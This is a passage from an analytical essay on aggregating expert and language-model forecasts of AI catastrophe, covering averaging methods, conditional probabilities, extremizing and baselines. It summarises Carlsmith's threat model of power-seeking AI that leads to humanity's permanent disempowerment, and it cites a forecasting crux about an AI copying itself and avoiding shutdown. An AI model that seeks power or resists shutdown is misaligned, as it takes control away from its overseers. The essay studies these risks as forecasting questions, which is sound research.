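A more serious objection is that the geometric mean of odds may have won only because it tends to be more extreme than the mean. Forecasts on Metaculus were badly underconfident before 2020, so almost any method that made them bolder would have helped. When both averages were made more extreme by whatever amount worked best in hindsight, their Brier scores were identical, and the geometric mean of odds did slightly better on the log score. On the latest 330 questions, from a period when the site's users were better calibrated, the Brier scores were 0.090 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.091 for the median and 0.094 for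 the mean.

A method can also score well because it offsets a particular crowd's bias. The geometric mean of probabilities, although inconsistent, had a Brier score of 0.114, slightly better than the geometric mean of odds. It pulls every estimate down, which offset Metaculus users' tendency to overestimate the chance that interesting events would happen. Its advantage disappeared in a later rerun, and AI researchers may have a different bias or none.

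The comparison also provides little evidence about risks of 1% or less. Metaculus accepted only whole percentages up to 99% at the time, according to a comment on *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* Nobody could enter 0.01%, so the test left out the extreme answers, where the methods differ most. On the hypothetical panel, raising the lowest answer to 1% narrows the gap between the mean and the geometric mean of odds from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2.5. A 1978 experiment by Seaver found little difference between the two methods when groups of four answered trivia questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%.

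A better test is possible in principle. Organizers could collect 50 questions about unlikely events and allow answers with several decimal places. If the answers to each question were as spread out as the panel's, the mean would predict six or seven events in total and the geometric mean of odds would predict one, so the outcome would probably show clearly which was more accurate. Telling 1% from 0.1% would take several hundred questions. Even then, the forecasters would need to be about as well informed on those questions as experts are on extinction, which is hard to arrange because no one has ever received feedback on a forecast of extinction.

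For now, the Metaculus scores are a decent reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds, or the median, when many practiced forecasters answer an ordinary question. But the choice of average for estimates of extinction risk from AI depends less on those scores than on a judgment about why the respondents disagree.

### Skew in the AI surveys

Surveys of AI risk usually publish a median, a mean or both, and seldom a geometric mean of odds. The gap between the mean and the median can be large:

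| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023: extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023: "extremely bad" long-run outcome of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026: extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |

In all three cases the mean is higher than the median because the answers are skewed. When the median is 5%, an answer can be at most five percentage points below it but up to 95 points above it. One answer of 85% raises the mean as much as sixteen answers of 0% lower it. Answers can fall further below a median of 25%, so the safety leaders' mean is only about a third higher than their median. Even so, the nine leaders who answered 70% or more account for nearly a third of that mean.

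The two questions for AI researchers got the same median answer, so an analyst who looked only at medians would miss the likely effect of the answer format.

Whether the geometric mean of odds falls above or below the median depends on the skew in log odds, which can differ from the skew in probabilities. On the hypothetical panel, the 0.01% answer pulls it below the median. The safety leaders' lowest answer was 5%, and the middle half of them answered between 14% and 50%, a range that extends further above 25% than below it even in log odds. Their geometric mean of odds is therefore probably close to the median or a little above it. For the AI researchers, it could be well below 5%, depending on how many answered 0% and which floor the analyst picked.

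Reports of the 2023 survey should therefore give both the median of 5% and the mean of 16%, and add that more than half of the researchers gave less than 10%. The mean is the better starting point for budgeting for expected losses if the people who gave high answers have a coherent case for them, but it is much too high if they were guessing.

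## Combining answers to conditional questions

Many estimates of AI risk come from multiplying answers. A person gives the chance that someone builds powerful AI by a certain date, then the chance of a catastrophe if that happens, and the product is the chance of both. With a panel, an analyst can multiply each person's answers and average the products, or average the answers to each question and multiply the averages. The order matters even for two people:

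| | Powerful AI by the date | Catastrophe if so | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Respondent B | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Multiplying first and then taking the mean of the two products gives 22.6%. Taking the mean for each question first gives 50% and 25.5%, and their product is 12.8%. With the geometric mean of odds, multiplying first gives the lower figure, 2.8%, and averaging first gives 4.6%.

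For the mean, the gap exists because A gave the higher answer to both questions. In general,

mean of the products = product of the means + covariance.

To find the covariance, we multiply each person's distance from the mean on one question by their distance on the other, then average the results across people. A is 40 points above the mean on one question and 24.5 points above it on the other, and B is below by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.245, or 9.8 percentage points. If A and B swapped their answers to the second question, each question's average would stay the same, but the average product of each person's two answers would fall to 3%.

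Answers about AI are probably correlated in this way. Someone who thinks that machines will soon outperform people at most things has reason to expect trouble controlling them, while someone who thinks the technology is overrated tends to give low answers to both questions. Multiplying the averages combines A's confidence that powerful AI is coming with B's confidence that it would be harmless, although neither of them holds both views.

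Correlation explains little of the gap for the geometric mean of odds. After the same swap, multiplying first would give 2.1% instead of 2.8%, still less than half of 4.6%. The main cause is the conversion to odds. A's 90% is 9 to 1, which exactly cancels B's 1 to 9 and makes the combined answer to the first question 50%. If A first multiplies 90% by 50%, the result is 45%, or 9 to 11, so A no longer has high odds to offset B's low ones.

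### LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios

Scenario questions work in a similar way. In LEAP's ninth round, held in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2100, the experts' median forecast was 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress, and 5% with no condition.

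The law of total probability links such answers. A person's overall probability should equal the probability of each scenario times the risk in that scenario, added up over all the scenarios. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and rapid progress had probability w, then

2% × (1 − w) + 10% × w = 5%,

which makes w 37.5%. The same calculation works for the other two dates, using the 0.3% for 2030 that the Forecasting Research Institute reports:

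| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | No condition | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 37.5% |

The last column should be the same in every row, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030, whatever the date of the catastrophe. But the mismatch is small. If the chance of rapid progress were 25%, the overall figure for 2100 would be 4%, and people who answer in round numbers are more likely to write 5%.

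LEAP also has a moderate scenario, so its figures can be consistent under a wider range of weights. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for the state of AI in 2030. The economists' averages were 38.6% for slow progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. With those weights, LEAP's three figures for 2100 are consistent if the risk under moderate progress is about 6%. With the predicted vote shares from *Introducing LEAP*, 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, that risk would have to be 4.4%. Both values are plausible because they fall between the 2% risk under slow progress and the 10% risk under rapid progress, so we can't tell from the published figures which weights the experts had in mind.

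The figures don't have to agree at all, because they are medians. Suppose that three people all give rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, and that each of them is perfectly consistent:

| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 1% | 17% | 5% |
| Emil | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Farah | 6% | 10% | 7% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The medians match LEAP's and imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress, which nobody on this panel believes. This can happen because the median in each column can come from a different person. Means would satisfy the law here, but only because all three panelists gave the scenarios the same probabilities. Real respondents disagree about those probabilities. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, a quarter of the AI experts gave slow progress a probability of 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. If the people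 who expect rapid progress also think it more dangerous, multiplying average scenario probabilities by average risks will give too low a total, as it did for A and B.

The law also requires the scenarios to cover every possibility. A commenter on titotal's post about LEAP thought even the slow scenario too ambitious, since it includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, and gave it less than a 1 in 1,000 chance by the end of 2030. A world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow, because LEAP's question is about which scenario matches best. But a respondent estimating the risk in the slow scenario may picture it exactly as described and leave out worlds with even less progress.

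### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate of this kind is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which first appeared as a draft in 2021. Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

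| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended, high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
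| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith called the 5% "highly-unstable" and said that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. A three-premise version of the argument in an appendix also came to about 5%, but Carlsmith warned that this was a weak check because he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, he raised the estimate to over 10% a year later. The product also covers only one route to disaster and leaves out people using obedient AI systems to do terrible things, so the total risk from AI must be at least as high.

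Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to go through the same steps. Ben Garfinkel's answers came to 0.4%, Daniel Kokotajlo's to 65% and Nate Soares's to more than 77%. Fairly ordinary differences at each step can produce totals this far apart. If all six of a person's steps had the same probability, a total of 0.4% would require 40% at each step, Carlsmith's 5.1% would require 61%, and 77% would require 96%. A gap between 40% and 96% at only one step would change the total by a factor of about two and a half. Because the lower answers tend to come from the same person at every step, the highest total is almost 200 times the lowest.

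Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he called that number "much too low". He objected in part to the breakdown itself, which presents a catastrophe as a chain of things that all have to go wrong. One could equally list things that all have to go right. If humanity had to pass six tests and had a 90% chance of passing each one, the chance of failing at least one would be 47%. The arithmetic is right either way, but a list of steps encourages people to express doubt at each one, and the doubts multiply. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Ten steps at 90% each give a product of 35%, and a respondent who forgets to assume that the earlier steps have happened will give the later ones probabilities that are too low. This seems a real danger with six steps, though it is hard to say how much it lowered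 Carlsmith's estimate, since the version with three premises gave about the same answer.

### Treating each step as uncertain

Froolow's essay *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) argued that multiplying one best guess per step hides how often the true risk might be tiny. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of three online communities interested in AI risk, using Carlsmith's steps with some changes. The survey dropped the 2070 deadline and separated out-of-control AI from AI that does what its users want. The analysis then followed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no signs of alien civilizations:

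1. For each step, draw one respondent's answer at random. A single run can therefore mix the answers of six different people.
2. Multiply the answers.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times, and treat each product as the risk in one possible world.

About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The results skew low because one small answer makes the whole product small, and no other answer can exceed 100% to offset it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% when the calculation ignored the uncertainty in each step.

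Most of that drop came from the choice of summary statistic. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds across the 5,000 products, and Froolow put their plain mean at perhaps 15%. When a simulation draws each step independently, however widely the answers vary, the mean of the products must equal the product of the step means, apart from random noise. For example, mixing A's and B's answers gives four equally likely products, 45%, 5%, 0.9% and 0.1%. Their mean is 12.8%, which equals the product of the two step averages, but their median is 3% and their geometric mean of odds is 2.4%.

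The mean is the relevant summary for a decision, as it was for two equally credible camps when exactly one is right. We can't tell which of the simulated worlds we live in, so the chance of a catastrophe is the average of their risks.

One reader of *Dissolving AI Risk* asked whether any meaning of probability would support taking a geometric mean over worlds. Another replied that the geometric mean of odds is a good default, with exceptions, for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people. That may be right, but it doesn't justify the 1.6% figure, because the simulated products are not anyone's forecasts. Most of them mix several people's answers, and the essay interprets them as worlds we might live in.

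The comparison with aliens makes the argument look stronger than it is. Froolow borrowed an example in which a coin flip decides whether the universe contains ten billion alien civilizations or none. The average is five billion, yet finding none shouldn't surprise anyone. The question in that example is how likely it is that there are none, which can't be worked out from the average alone. In the AI calculation, each possible world has its own probability of catastrophe, so the average is the overall probability of catastrophe, which is what the calculation is meant to find.

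Froolow regarded the distribution as more important than the 1.6%, and it can show which research would best tell safe worlds from dangerous ones. The simulation pointed to research on whether people could stop an AI system trying to take power. But the distribution depends on drawing the answer to each step independently, and Froolow acknowledged that correlated answers would break the method. If worried respondents are worried at every step, mixing their answers with other people's makes very dangerous and very safe worlds look rarer than the respondents believe. Mixing also lowers the mean, so even 15% could be too low as a summary of what these 42 people thought.

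### Keeping each person's answers together

An analyst who has the individual answers should multiply each person's answers together before choosing how to average the results, so that every combination in the average is one that somebody holds. The data file therefore needs to show which answers came from the same person. An organizer can easily lose that information by publishing a separate list for each question.

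To estimate how much of the total risk of catastrophe this century comes from AI, the Forecasting Research Institute divided each expert's estimate of the risk from AI by the same expert's estimate of the risk from all causes, then took the median of these ratios. The median was 67% if AI progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. Under rapid progress, dividing the median risk from AI (10%) by the median risk from all causes (15%) happens to give 67% as well, but the two methods can give different results.

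Individual answers also let an organizer catch mistakes. Karger and colleagues checked whether each participant's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and whether the conditional forecasts were compatible with the unconditional one. They invited people who failed a check to revise their answers, and the revisions changed the combined forecasts only slightly. The same data showed that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from what they thought highly capable AI would do to it, and less from how fast they expected AI to progress. The same calculation for catastrophe would show whether a skeptic doubts that powerful AI is coming or that it would be dangerous.

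When only the step averages are available, an analyst can't recover the mean of the products but can set limits on it. For two steps with means a and b, it is at most the smaller of the two and at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). For A and B, this allows anything from 0% to 25.5%. Surveys often include a question about the overall probability as well. If so, the analyst should report both the average of those answers and the product of the step averages, and label each. If not, the analyst should label the product as a product of averages and give the range that the means allow.

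## When shared evidence justifies a more extreme aggregate

As the example of the two doctors showed, the best estimate can lie outside the range of the answers. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example with a basket that holds a fair coin and a coin with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random, and two people estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees the coin land heads once. The two-headed coin is twice as likely as the fair one to land heads, so each person moves from odds of 1:1 to 2:1 and reports 2/3.

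If both people watched the same flip, they have only one piece of evidence, so the combined answer should also be 2/3. If they watched different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the combined answer should be 4/5. The analyst receives the same two answers in both cases, so no formula that uses only those answers can be right in both. The analyst also has to know, or assume, how much evidence the two people share.

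Moving the aggregate from 2/3 to 4/5 is an example of extremizing. The general formula, in log odds, is

L = L0 + d × (mean L − L0),

where mean L is the average of the individual log odds, L0 is the log odds of the baseline and d is the extremizing factor. The baseline for the coins is 50%, the probability before anyone saw a flip, so L0 is zero. An answer of 2/3 is 0.69 in log odds. If d is 1, the formula gives the geometric mean of odds, which is 2/3. If d is 2, it gives 1.39, or 4/5. A factor between 1 and 2 suits two people who share some of their evidence, and a factor below 1 pulls the aggregate back toward the baseline.

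### The partial-information model

Satopää and colleagues extended the idea to forecasters whose evidence partly overlaps. Their model works as follows:

1. There is a large pool of tiny pieces of information, each of which counts for or against the event. The event happens if the total is positive.
2. Each forecaster sees part of the pool and knows the sum of that part. The rest is as likely to count for the event as against it.
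3. Each forecaster reports the probability that the total is positive. Someone who has seen nothing says 50%, and someone who has seen everything says 0% or 100%.
4. The analyst works out the best estimate from the forecasters' answers, the share of the pool that each has seen, and the amount of overlap.

Suppose that two forecasters have each seen 30% of the pool and both report 2/3. The model then gives these estimates:

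| Share of each person's information that the other also has | Best combined estimate |
|---|---|
| All | 67% |
| Half | 73% |
| None | 87% |

The last figure is higher than the 80% for two separate coin flips because the two forecasters have seen 60% of what decides the outcome, which leaves less that could prove them wrong.

When the forecasters' evidence overlaps completely, the model's best aggregate is a plain average. As the overlap falls, the best aggregate gradually becomes more like a vote, in which each person's evidence adds to the total. Satopää and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the forecasts of people who work closely together, and using methods that produce a more extreme aggregate for people who have deliberately studied different sources.

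The model also helps explain why teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing. Two people who have each seen 90% of the pool must have at least 80% of it in common, so neither can add much to what the other knows. Superforecasters are well informed and share what they find with their teammates, which increases the overlap further.

In a small test on 123 questions about world events, answered by 44 superforecasters, the model's estimates had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.128 for averaging log odds and 0.132 for the plain mean. The model didn't learn from past results. It estimated how much the forecasters' information overlapped from their forecasts alone, treating answers far from 50% as a sign of well-informed people and similar answers as a sign of shared sources.

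That principle could fail badly for AI risk. If a panel's answers run from 0.01% to 50%, the model would imply that the panelists have very different sources, even if they have all read the same papers and disagree about what those papers show. The model assumes that every forecaster is calibrated, so it cannot account for someone who misreads the evidence.

Some evidence is useful only in combination, and no extremizing factor can recover the right answer from forecasts based on the separate pieces. In an example from Neyman, two people each see one of two random bits, and the event happens if the bits differ. One bit alone doesn't help predict the event, so both people say 50%, although the two bits together determine the outcome. Extremizing multiplies the aggregate's distance from the baseline, which is zero here, so the aggregate stays at 50%. Something similar could happen if one expert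 knows how capable an unreleased AI system is and another knows how poorly its developer controls it.

### The effective number of respondents

A formula for d is useful for a survey with hundreds of respondents. The simplest one assumes that all n respondents start from the same baseline and are equally well informed. Each sees a signal x, drawn from a bell curve with variance σ² and a mean that is positive (μ) if the event is going to happen and negative (−μ) if it isn't. Once the outcome is fixed, any two respondents' signals have a correlation of ρ. Their evidence is independent if ρ is 0 and identical if ρ is 1.

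1. Divide the height of the first bell curve at x by the height of the second. The result, e^(2μx/σ²), is how strongly the signal favors the event. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of respondent i are Lᵢ = L0 + 2μxᵢ/σ².
2. Average the signals. Because the respondents are interchangeable, the average x̄ contains everything that the separate signals reveal about the outcome. It has the same two possible means, μ and −μ, but its variance is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.
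3. Treat x̄ as a single signal with that variance. Bayes' rule now gives L = L0 + [n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)] × 2μx̄/σ².
4. Replace 2μx̄/σ² with mean L − L0, which is the same quantity. This gives the extremizing formula, with

d = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Neyman proves a more general result for a baseline of 50%. It allows some respondents to know more than others and each pair to have its own correlation. The best aggregate is still a weighted sum of log odds, but the weights differ. A respondent whose only source is a garbled account of another respondent's evidence would get no weight.

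The factor d can be read as the effective number of independent respondents:

| Respondents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 300 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

As the number of respondents grows, d approaches 1/ρ. If the correlation is 0.3, the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI together have about as much evidence as three or four people with independent evidence. A survey of 300 would have collected nearly as much. The extra respondents give a more precise picture of what AI researchers believe, but they add hardly any evidence about AI. An analyst who wants to extremize should therefore worry much more about ρ than about sample size.

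The formula also assumes that people interpret their own evidence correctly. If everyone moves twice as far from the baseline in log odds as their evidence warrants, the best factor is half as large, so 3.3 becomes about 1.7. If they move more than 3.3 times as far as warranted, the best factor is below 1, and the analyst should pull the aggregate toward the baseline. Overconfidence and shared evidence both reduce d, and the analyst can't tell from a single set of answers how much of each is present.

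### Why the baseline decides the direction

Forecasters often extremize away from 50%, and Satopää and colleagues use 50% in their model because it seems "as uninformative as possible". For a rare event, extremizing away from 50% can push the aggregate in the wrong direction.

Suppose two experts both start at 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. Each then sees independent evidence that favors the event by five to one. Their odds become 5 to 99, so both report 4.8%. Someone who had all the evidence would multiply the original odds by 25 and get 25 to 99, or 20%. The extremizing formula gives the same answer with a baseline of 1% and d = 2. With a baseline of 50% and the same d, it gives 0.25%, a quarter of the probability the experts started with, although neither has seen evidence against the event. This happens because the 50% baseline makes the formula count the event's rarity twice, as if each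 expert had discovered it separately.

The geometric mean of odds for the hypothetical panel of five is 2.2%. With a modest factor of 1.5, the extremized figure depends on the baseline as follows:

| Baseline | Aggregate with d = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.34% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.7% |
| 0.01% | 25% |

It may seem odd that a lower baseline gives a higher aggregate. But the panel's answers are the same in every row, so the lower people started, the more evidence they must have seen to get where they are. We can also write the formula as

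L = d × mean L − (d − 1) × L0,

where the baseline has a minus sign. Making the baseline odds ten times smaller multiplies the aggregate odds by 10^(d − 1). That is about 3 when d is 1.5, but about 200 when d is 3.3.

With larger factors, the range of possible aggregates quickly becomes absurdly wide. If the five panelists' signals have a correlation of 0.3, the factor d is 2.27, and the aggregate is 0.02% with a 50% baseline but 54% with a 0.1% baseline. Because the baseline changes the result this much, it is the most important number to report alongside an extremized estimate of AI risk.

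### No agreed baseline for AI catastrophe

A doctor can use the frequency of a disease as a baseline, but AI catastrophe has no such frequency. Choosing 50% treats extinction and survival as equally plausible. The same reasoning would give 20% to the worst outcome in ESPAI's question about HLMI, because that question lists five outcomes. If mammal species typically last a million years, the baseline for extinction in a given century is about 0.01%, but that baseline comes from species that never built advanced AI.

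People who forecast AI risk don't agree on a starting point either. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives a full account of Karger's project, which had 11 skeptical and 11 concerned participants. The skeptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, including the extinction of large mammals on most continents. These comparisons suggest very different probabilities even before anyone considers evidence about current AI systems.

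If respondents have different baselines, the extremizing formula doesn't apply, because it assumes they all share one. Suppose a skeptic started at 0.01% and moved up to 0.12%, while a concerned participant started at 50% and moved down to 20%. The skeptic has seen evidence that favors catastrophe by 12 to 1, and the concerned participant has seen evidence against it by 4 to 1. If the evidence is independent, together it favors catastrophe by 3 to 1. That raises the skeptic's original 0.01% to 0.03% and the concerned participant's original 50% to 75%. They could accept all of each other's evidence and end up further apart than they were before sharing it.

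A better baseline would be the probability that a sensible person would give after seeing only the evidence that all the respondents share. The analyst would then add only each respondent's private evidence. With this baseline, d can be as large as the number of respondents if their private evidence is independent. Finding the baseline is difficult, although asking respondents to predict one another's answers can help. If respondents have almost no private evidence, there is nothing to add. Any differences between their answers must then come from how they interpret the shared evidence, and multiplying those differences would only magnify their mistakes.

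### Whether AI experts disagree because of private evidence

Some AI experts have private evidence. An employee of an AI company, for example, may have tested a system the public has never seen. But most arguments about extinction appear in papers, books and blog posts that anyone can read.

Letting people talk is one way to find out how much private evidence matters. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarizes Robert Aumann's proof that if two rational people start with identical probabilities, and each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their current probabilities must be the same. Neyman describes a later result by Scott Aaronson, which shows that such people soon come close to agreeing if they take turns stating a probability and revising it in light of what the other said, even without explaining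 their reasons. Many philosophers doubt that Aumann's theorem tells us much about real disputes, mainly because real people rarely start with identical probabilities. Persistent disagreement after a long discussion may reflect such different starting points, so it is a warning against using a formula with one shared baseline.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds during the XPT's four months of discussion, despite the rewards for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had methodically sifted evidence about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be proved wrong. Consistent with this explanation, the participants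 most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

Tournament participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks. Private evidence about AI would not normally make someone more worried about nuclear war. A general belief that civilization is fragile would raise all three estimates, and so would a habit of giving high answers to questions about disasters. Either would make people's answers differ without giving the analyst separate evidence about AI to add up.

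### What the adversarial collaboration changed

Some readers of the XPT results thought the two sides hadn't engaged enough with each other. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

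Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, and the concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online, and every two weeks they had a video call with someone from the other group in which they had to summarize each other's views. Most of the skeptics also questioned specialists in AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy (which funded the project) and a British research agency.

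| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

In percentage points, the gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9. In log odds, it shrank by only about 8%, from 5.8 to 5.3. Even this overstates how much the groups persuaded each other. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from debating AI, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

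Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming doesn't explain it either, because the median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

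The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between the typical skeptic and concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If the groups disagreed mainly because they had different information about today's AI systems, we would expect at least one near-term question to close more of the gap.

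Another crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was most likely a crux because people would take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new information. That is reasonable, but it means that the members of each group already rely on one another's judgment, so eleven of them provide much less independent evidence than eleven strangers would.

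These results weaken the usual case for extremizing estimates of AI extinction risk. That case depends on each person knowing something the others don't. After months of discussion, the groups had presumably shared most of what they could put into words, but their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100. The remaining gap looks more like a disagreement about which probability to start from and how far to trust a long theoretical argument than a difference in information.

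### Could there still be separate evidence?

A defender of extremizing can reply that hearing each other's evidence makes no difference if people ignore it. Suppose the two people with the coin watch different flips and describe what they saw, but neither believes the other. Both still report 2/3, and the right answer is still 4/5. If they had believed each other, both would have reported 4/5, and extremizing with d = 2 would have counted each flip twice and given 94%. On this view, the XPT participants' stubbornness is a reason to extremize, because each answer still reflects only one person's evidence.

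The reply works if people wrongly dismissed good evidence, but not if they understood the same argument and judged its strength differently. In that case there is only one piece of evidence, and at least one person has misjudged it. The adversarial collaboration fits the second case better. The skeptics generally knew the theoretical arguments for AI risk and found them unpersuasive, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The concerned participants put more trust in arguments with many steps.

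The discussions may also have been too shallow for people to share what they knew. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results, one participant remembered waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous users. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The later project fixed many of these problems but produced about as little agreement.

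But the later project also had a selection problem. Its skeptics had all given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT, so anyone the tournament's arguments had persuaded to go above that was excluded. The project shows how hard it is to change committed people's minds, and a random group of forecasters might have moved further. Small changes are also common when scholars in other fields try adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and most of the others said it was complicated.

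The private evidence most likely to remain is experience that people can't easily pass on. A superforecaster may have watched hundreds of predictions of sudden change fail, while an AI researcher may have watched systems gain abilities that nobody expected. Each can describe this to the other, but a description is less convincing than years of seeing it happen. Satopää and colleagues would count such experience as separate information, because in their framework even two people who read the same article have different information if they use different parts of it.

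Even so, adding up this kind of evidence may not make the aggregate much more extreme. If the right baseline lies between the two groups' answers, the evidence from their experiences partly cancels out. The geometric mean of odds for 0.12% and 20% is 1.7%. Treating each group as one independent respondent (d = 2) changes this to 2.9% with a baseline of 1% and 0.6% with a baseline of 5%. Extremizing has a large effect mainly when the baseline is close to one group's answer or outside the range, and the groups disagree about where the baseline lies.

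For extinction from AI, it therefore seems best to leave d at 1 unless the analyst can name the separate evidence that the experts have. Employees of four companies who had each tested a different unreleased system would plausibly have such evidence, whereas a thousand researchers who follow the same public debate would not.

### Four language models as a panel

The overlap is probably even greater among the four language models whose forecasts appear on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The dashboard uses the eligible models that score highest on a general index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. At launch in September 2026, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

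The 6% probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 is the unweighted median of the four models' forecasts. The medians for 2030 and 2100 were 0.47% and 12.3%. For 2050, Opus 5's forecast was the lowest, at 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's was the highest, at 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the four forecasts were therefore fairly similar.

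The models' agreement is weak evidence that 6% is right. They learned from much of the same public text, which very likely included earlier surveys of AI risk and the arguments about them. Models from the same company probably also share training data and methods. If they all learned the same mistake, four models will repeat it just as one would.

With four respondents and a correlation of 0.9, d is only 1.08. Applying this to the 6% median gives 4.9% with a baseline of 50% and 8.2% with a baseline of 0.1%. A correlation of 0.3 would make d 2.1, and the same two baselines would give 0.3% and 86%. The institute's plain median is a sensible choice, since nobody has shown that the models draw on different information.

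The institute's main reason for trusting such forecasts is that a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026. That result supports taking a single model's answer seriously, but it doesn't make the other three answers independent of it. Combining AIRO's 6% with LEAP's 2% raises the same problem. If a model's forecast draws on LEAP's reports, it partly repeats the experts' judgments, so averaging the two figures would count some of the experts' evidence twice.

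Researchers can test extremizing on language models by controlling some of what the models read. They could give several copies of one model different sets of documents, give another copy all the documents, and check whether extremizing the separate forecasts brings them closer to the forecast of the copy that read everything. The copies would share everything they learned in training, which would serve as their common baseline. Researchers can't run this experiment on human experts, because the experts can't forget what they have already read.

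## Setting the size of the adjustment

An analyst who believes respondents hold separate evidence still needs a value for the extremizing factor d. The analyst can fit it to questions whose outcomes are known, or derive it from assumptions about what respondents know. Nobody can fit it to forecasts of human extinction, so any value used for AI risk has to come from questions on other subjects or from theory.

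### Fitting d to resolved questions

The fitting itself is simple:

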